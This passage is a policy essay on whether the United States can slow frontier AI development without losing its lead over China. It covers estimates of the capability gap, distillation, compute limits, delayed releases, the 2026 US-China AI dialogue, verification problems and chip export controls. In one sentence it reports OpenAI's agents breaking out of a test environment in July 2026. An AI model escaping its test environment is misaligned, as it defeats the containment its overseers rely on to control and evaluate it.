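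He cites as evidence that leads don't last the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. If a rival can catch up that quickly, a lead of a few months gained by dropping a safety rule soon disappears. But such a rival can also overtake quickly, which makes slowing down feel riskier. Even a short lead could be decisive if AI began to speed up its own development.

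The evidence that regulation costs little is weaker. Abiri cites a trial in which 67 percent of participants said that a government framework for managing AI risks had streamlined their work. The framework is voluntary, so the trial can't show what a compulsory one would cost. He also cites a 15 percent increase in funding for financial companies in a "regulatory sandbox", where a regulator lets firms test new products under supervision. A sandbox often relaxes the normal rules, so its success is weak evidence about the effects of strict ones. An 80 percent rise in European AI investment doesn't show that regulation attracts money either, because investors were putting more into AI almost everywhere.

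His argument about security is stronger. A country that removes safeguards exposes its own people first, whether to cyberattacks, terrorists who use AI to design a biological weapon or, eventually, systems that nobody can control. Some rules against these dangers are worth having even if no other country adopts them.

American policy since 2025 partly supports him. The administration removed Biden's reporting rules, then less than 17 months later asked developers for early access to their models because the models had become a threat to the country's computer systems. Biden's rules would at least have given officials a legal right to the developers' test results, while under Order 14409 they depend on companies volunteering.

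Deregulation has been less mutual than the title of Abiri's paper, "Mutually Assured Deregulation", suggests. China kept its binding rules after Washington dropped its own, the EU gained new powers over frontier models, and American states kept passing laws. Britain comes closest to Abiri's description, though it never had a frontier law to repeal. Abiri concludes that the only way to win is "not to play". That advice works for a rule that protects a country's own people and imposes little burden, even if the country's rivals ignore it. If a rule would slow frontier development by months, the advice works only when the danger avoided at home is greater than what the country loses by letting its rivals go ahead.

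## What a country would lose by slowing down alone

The usual objection to slowing AI development in the United States is that China would take the lead. This objection combines several claims, each of which could be true without the others: that China is close behind, that it could keep advancing without American models to learn from, that it wouldn't also slow down, and that Chinese companies would collect the revenue American ones gave up.

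### How far behind China is

By most estimates, the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI combines many test results into one score and measures how long Chinese models take to match the scores of earlier American ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran nine benchmarks, including two whose questions developers could not have trained on. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute compared open Chinese models with closed frontier models.

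| Source | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best from 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| British institute, in NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

The British institute had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap may be shrinking. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Stanford's AI Index suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. This can be consistent with the other estimates, because a small difference in test scores can take months to close.

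Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count the months. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. scaling01 discusses this problem in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose a Chinese model scores 145 in December, and American models scored 144 in April and 148 in August. The gap is eight months measured from the April model and four months measured from the August model. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 145 in May, which gives a gap of seven months.

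Comparing release dates also understates the American lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, argued in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. It adds about two months to the lead to account for this, but that number is the writer's guess.

### What China gains by following

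A US slowdown would change how far Chinese models trail American ones, so the current gap isn't enough to show what the US would lose. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation (training one model on another's answers).

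ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. Following takes less effort than leading because Chinese companies can distill American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data months later, when it is much cheaper.

The estimate relies on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese developers, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. IFP calculates from the past relationship between computing power and capability that this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for the Chinese developers, which leaves a gap close to the one researchers observe. ChinaTalk suspects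 that China gains slightly more than 6.5 months by following the American developers, because distillation is only part of the benefit of following.

The evidence for the 6.5-month figure is weak. IFP based it partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. In one experiment, described in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it was trained on 800,000 examples. But those examples came from DeepSeek's own best model, and matching an American frontier model takes far more data.

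Chinese companies do seem to collect data on that scale. Anthropic reported in September that five of them had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

If Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently than American developers do, they depend less on following the Americans and would be less than 13 months behind without doing so. ChinaTalk finds this unconvincing, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and Chinese discoveries also spread to American companies.

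American companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research, is especially hard to protect. A company can hide its model's reasoning, but customers still see the code and the steps the model took, and they can run the code to check that it works.

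### If the United States limited computing power

One way the United States might slow down is to limit what developers can use, such as computing power or AI that automates research. ChinaTalk expects the country would then lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last.

American developers that gave up half their computing power would lose about 3.25 months of their lead, by a rough calculation from IFP's figures. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a quarter of that.

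How much of the lead would remain depends on whether China kept gaining as much by following. It might gain less as it got closer, because there would be less to copy.

| Cut in American computing power | Lead if China couldn't follow | Lead if following always recovers 6.5 months | Lead if following always recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
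| Three quarters | 6.5 months | 0 | 3.25 months |

The table assumes that China's own supply of chips doesn't change and that every doubling is worth the same. It also leaves out the danger that worries supporters of the race most, which is that a Chinese developer could gain months very quickly if it automated its research while American companies had agreed not to.

### If American companies delayed their releases

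In the other possibility ChinaTalk analyzes, American companies keep developing models but test them for longer before release. Suppose following American models puts Chinese developers about six months ahead of where they would otherwise be. If American companies delay each release by an extra six months, Chinese developers lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries' released models may hardly change.

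If an American company finishes a model at month 0, a Chinese developer could match it at month 13 by working alone, or 6.5 months after the model's release by following the American company, whichever comes first.

| Extra delay | American release | Chinese model matches it | Gap between released models | Gap since the American model was finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 0 | Month 6.5 | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
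| 6 months | Month 6 | Month 12.5 | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 9 months | Month 9 | Month 13 | 4 months | 13 months |

In this example, a six-month delay leaves the gap between the two public releases unchanged and nearly doubles the lead inside the laboratories. Past 6.5 months, the Chinese developer no longer waits for the American release, so any further delay narrows the public gap, and a 13-month delay would close it.

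The result depends on Chinese developers learning only from released models. Spies and researchers who change jobs can carry ideas out of a company before a release, and developers can keep distilling older models during the delay. If American companies stop distillation by other means, delaying a release also slows China less, although China would already be further behind.

As ChinaTalk acknowledges, delayed release isn't pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies. A delay gives more time to prevent misuse by customers, but it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking out of a test environment in July 2026.

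### Whether China would slow down too

Chinese progress would probably slow somewhat whatever Beijing decided, because Chinese developers would have fewer American advances to follow. Whether Beijing would deliberately slow down is harder to predict. The White House tightened its control over releases after Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking abilities. In *China's Mythos Moment*, Zhang asks whether Beijing would license a similar Chinese model, lock it down or let its developer release it.

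China has shown early signs of caution. Its commerce ministry has reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls, which could change how the companies release model weights, according to Trivium China. Such controls could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model abroad, but not from building it.

Smaller Chinese developers also have a strong reason to keep going. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai aren't profitable and have to keep releasing models to raise money, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. When Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, the head of Z.ai replied that it "won’t take that long".

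Those companies are competing at the frontier, but the Chinese government puts at least as much weight on adoption, as its AI Plus targets show. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that talk of a race obscures how the two countries' goals differ. It says the United States leads in the most sophisticated models and software, while China leads in physical AI, which includes robots. In Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), the first Chinese strength that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University lists is turning breakthroughs into practical uses.

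If Beijing mainly wants factories and hospitals to use AI, it loses little by agreeing to a limit on the most advanced models. But it could also want to lead in developing those models, and its priorities could change if a Chinese company got close to the lead.

### Where the revenue would go

If American companies slowed down, the sales they lost wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese companies. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about 2 percent of Anthropic's.

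Chinese companies earn little partly because most of them let anyone download their best models for free. Their models are already popular, and by July 2026 they made up seven of the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. In *Virtual Fireside*, aiproem attributes this popularity to price rather than capability.

Suppose a customer who spends $100 on an American model switches to a Chinese one that costs a fifth as much. The American company loses $100, but the Chinese developer gains at most $20, and gains nothing if the customer downloads the model and runs it on its own computers. Many other customers would keep using the American models already on sale.

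Given American developers' spending commitments, a long delay could still threaten a company even if no Chinese rival benefited.

### Months or years

How much the United States can slow down alone depends on how long the slowdown needs to last. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that many of the safety rules Americans have debated would cost the largest companies little, so they would barely reduce the American lead over China.

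Even Amodei's proposed speed limit would use up only part of the lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates how far different measures would push back an AI that fully automates AI research:

- Waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model for research would delay it by about two months.
- Waiting 14 days, as Anthropic has promised to do, would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept this up throughout the takeoff.

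He expects Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research would continue. These figures are medians from a model whose estimates range very widely. But if they are roughly right, the United States could adopt the longer wait and still be more than four months ahead, even if China didn't slow down.

Lifland thinks a slowdown needs to last many years, because he doubts researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. No estimate of the American lead is anywhere near that long. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly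 as it could without losing.

Amodei rejects a pause and is more confident than Lifland that companies can build AI safely. He wants the United States to slow down by less than its lead, keep that lead as large as possible and seek an agreement with China at the same time. The two disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is. If a few extra months of work would solve most of it, the United States has enough of a lead to do that work. But if the problem would take a decade to solve, slowing down alone until the lead is gone would only delay the danger slightly.

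The Trump administration doesn't want to give up any of the US lead in AI. Sacks put that lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". In Shenzhen in November, Trump said the technology needed watching but opposed any "globalist regulation" of it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Nobody in Washington seems to have decided how far ahead of China the United States must be before it can slow down. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people there and got no clear answer. She thinks the fear of China goes beyond the evidence. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. And of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

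Her argument is a warning to anyone who plans to build a bigger lead first and slow down later. Unless they agree in advance how large a lead is enough, a six-month lead is too small to allow a slowdown, and once it grows to twelve months it can seem too valuable to give up.

Chinese officials publicly present speed and safety as compatible. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should gallop "with both speed and stability". Xiao writes that China and the United States share a responsibility to cooperate, and suggests dialogue on safety standards, risk evaluation and crisis communication. Neither proposed a limit on how capable models may become. Xiao's article was written for a section of China Daily, a state newspaper, so it is better evidence of the position China wants to present than of what it would accept in a negotiation.

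### The dialogue that began in September

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 that their governments would talk about AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which differ in small ways.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
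| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Also agreed | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two presidents had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement says "AI" throughout. The difference matters little for now, but it could matter in a treaty, where a limit on superintelligence might cover only a few future systems and a limit on AI might cover almost everything.

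In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The incident channel would let each side warn the other promptly about serious accidents. That could reduce the risk, raised in RAND's role-play exercises, that a government would blame its rival for an accident.

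Before leaving for China, Bessent also said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

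The leaders exchanged views on AI in November, but neither VOA nor Rediff mentions a separate session of the new dialogue. VOA reports that the military understanding doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. The understanding doesn't define a military decision or human involvement, and it doesn't slow AI development. A warning channel and a spoken promise are easy to agree on because neither country gives up much.

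### What a mutual limit would have to verify

A real limit would last only if each country could notice cheating soon enough, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Inspectors would need to know:

- how many advanced chips each country has and where they are
- whether those chips are serving customers, training models or running research
- how capable the newest models are, including models that nobody outside the company has used
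- whether developers are using new models to build their successors.

Counting chips is hard, though it is the easiest of these tasks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China despite American controls. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, that is around a million chips.

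Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, Mint reports. Tracking could help inspectors find a hidden data centre, but it doesn't show whether the chips there are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. China is also unlikely to trust a system run by an American company, and the tracking doesn't cover Chinese-made chips.

Inspectors might not have to find every chip. If each doubling of computing power puts a country 3.25 months ahead, a country that secretly used 10 percent more than its share would gain only about two weeks. To gain the full 3.25 months, it would have to hide as much computing power as it declared. Better algorithms are a bigger problem, because a research team can make a model more capable without adding any chips.

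Rules about use would be even harder to check. To verify that a company waited 60 days before using a new model in its research, an inspector would need access to the company's internal records, which contain many secrets its rivals want. American companies already withhold some of this information from independent American evaluators. They would be far more reluctant to show it to Chinese officials, and Chinese companies would be similarly reluctant to show theirs to Americans.

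### Chip controls as leverage

American limits on chip exports could allow more time for pacing. According to Mint, IFP estimates that China rents nearly a quarter of its computing power abroad and gets another fifth from smuggled chips. In November the Commerce Department made such rentals much harder. Losing both sources would leave China with about 56 percent of its computing power and, by the same rough calculation, set it back by 2.7 months.

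That would bring the gap to about nine months, the upper end of the forecast reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Tencent has already said it will train its models more slowly and delay updates.

The advantage might not last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares computing power in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms under two scenarios. In one, the United States lets Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces strict controls on chip rentals, smuggling and sales.

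| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if China makes few advanced chips | In 2030, if China makes many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead whether or not China succeeds in making its own chips. But opponents of controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that they push China to make those chips sooner. If China succeeded because of strict controls, the United States would have a fivefold advantage in 2030, no more than if it had allowed access and China had failed. However, Beijing has already in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to encourage domestic production, so it may pursue self-reliance whatever Washington does.

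Export controls could also let the United States offer chips, or access to them, in return for a limit on frontier development, much as the leading state shares technology in Stafford and Trager's model. Renting out computing power would suit such a bargain better than selling chips, because an American cloud company can see how much a customer uses and cut off access after a breach. Beijing would dislike giving an American company that oversight and control.

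Amodei wants to seek agreement with China while "holding the line" on export controls, which would prevent the US from offering chips in exchange. The Commerce Department issued its new rule days before Trump left for Shenzhen, and the meeting still went ahead, so tighter controls don't rule out talks. Asking China to accept a binding limit is a much bigger request than asking it to talk. If the limit held both countries where they are now, China would be agreeing to stay behind, and it has little reason to do that unless it gets something in return or fears the technology as much as it fears losing the competition.
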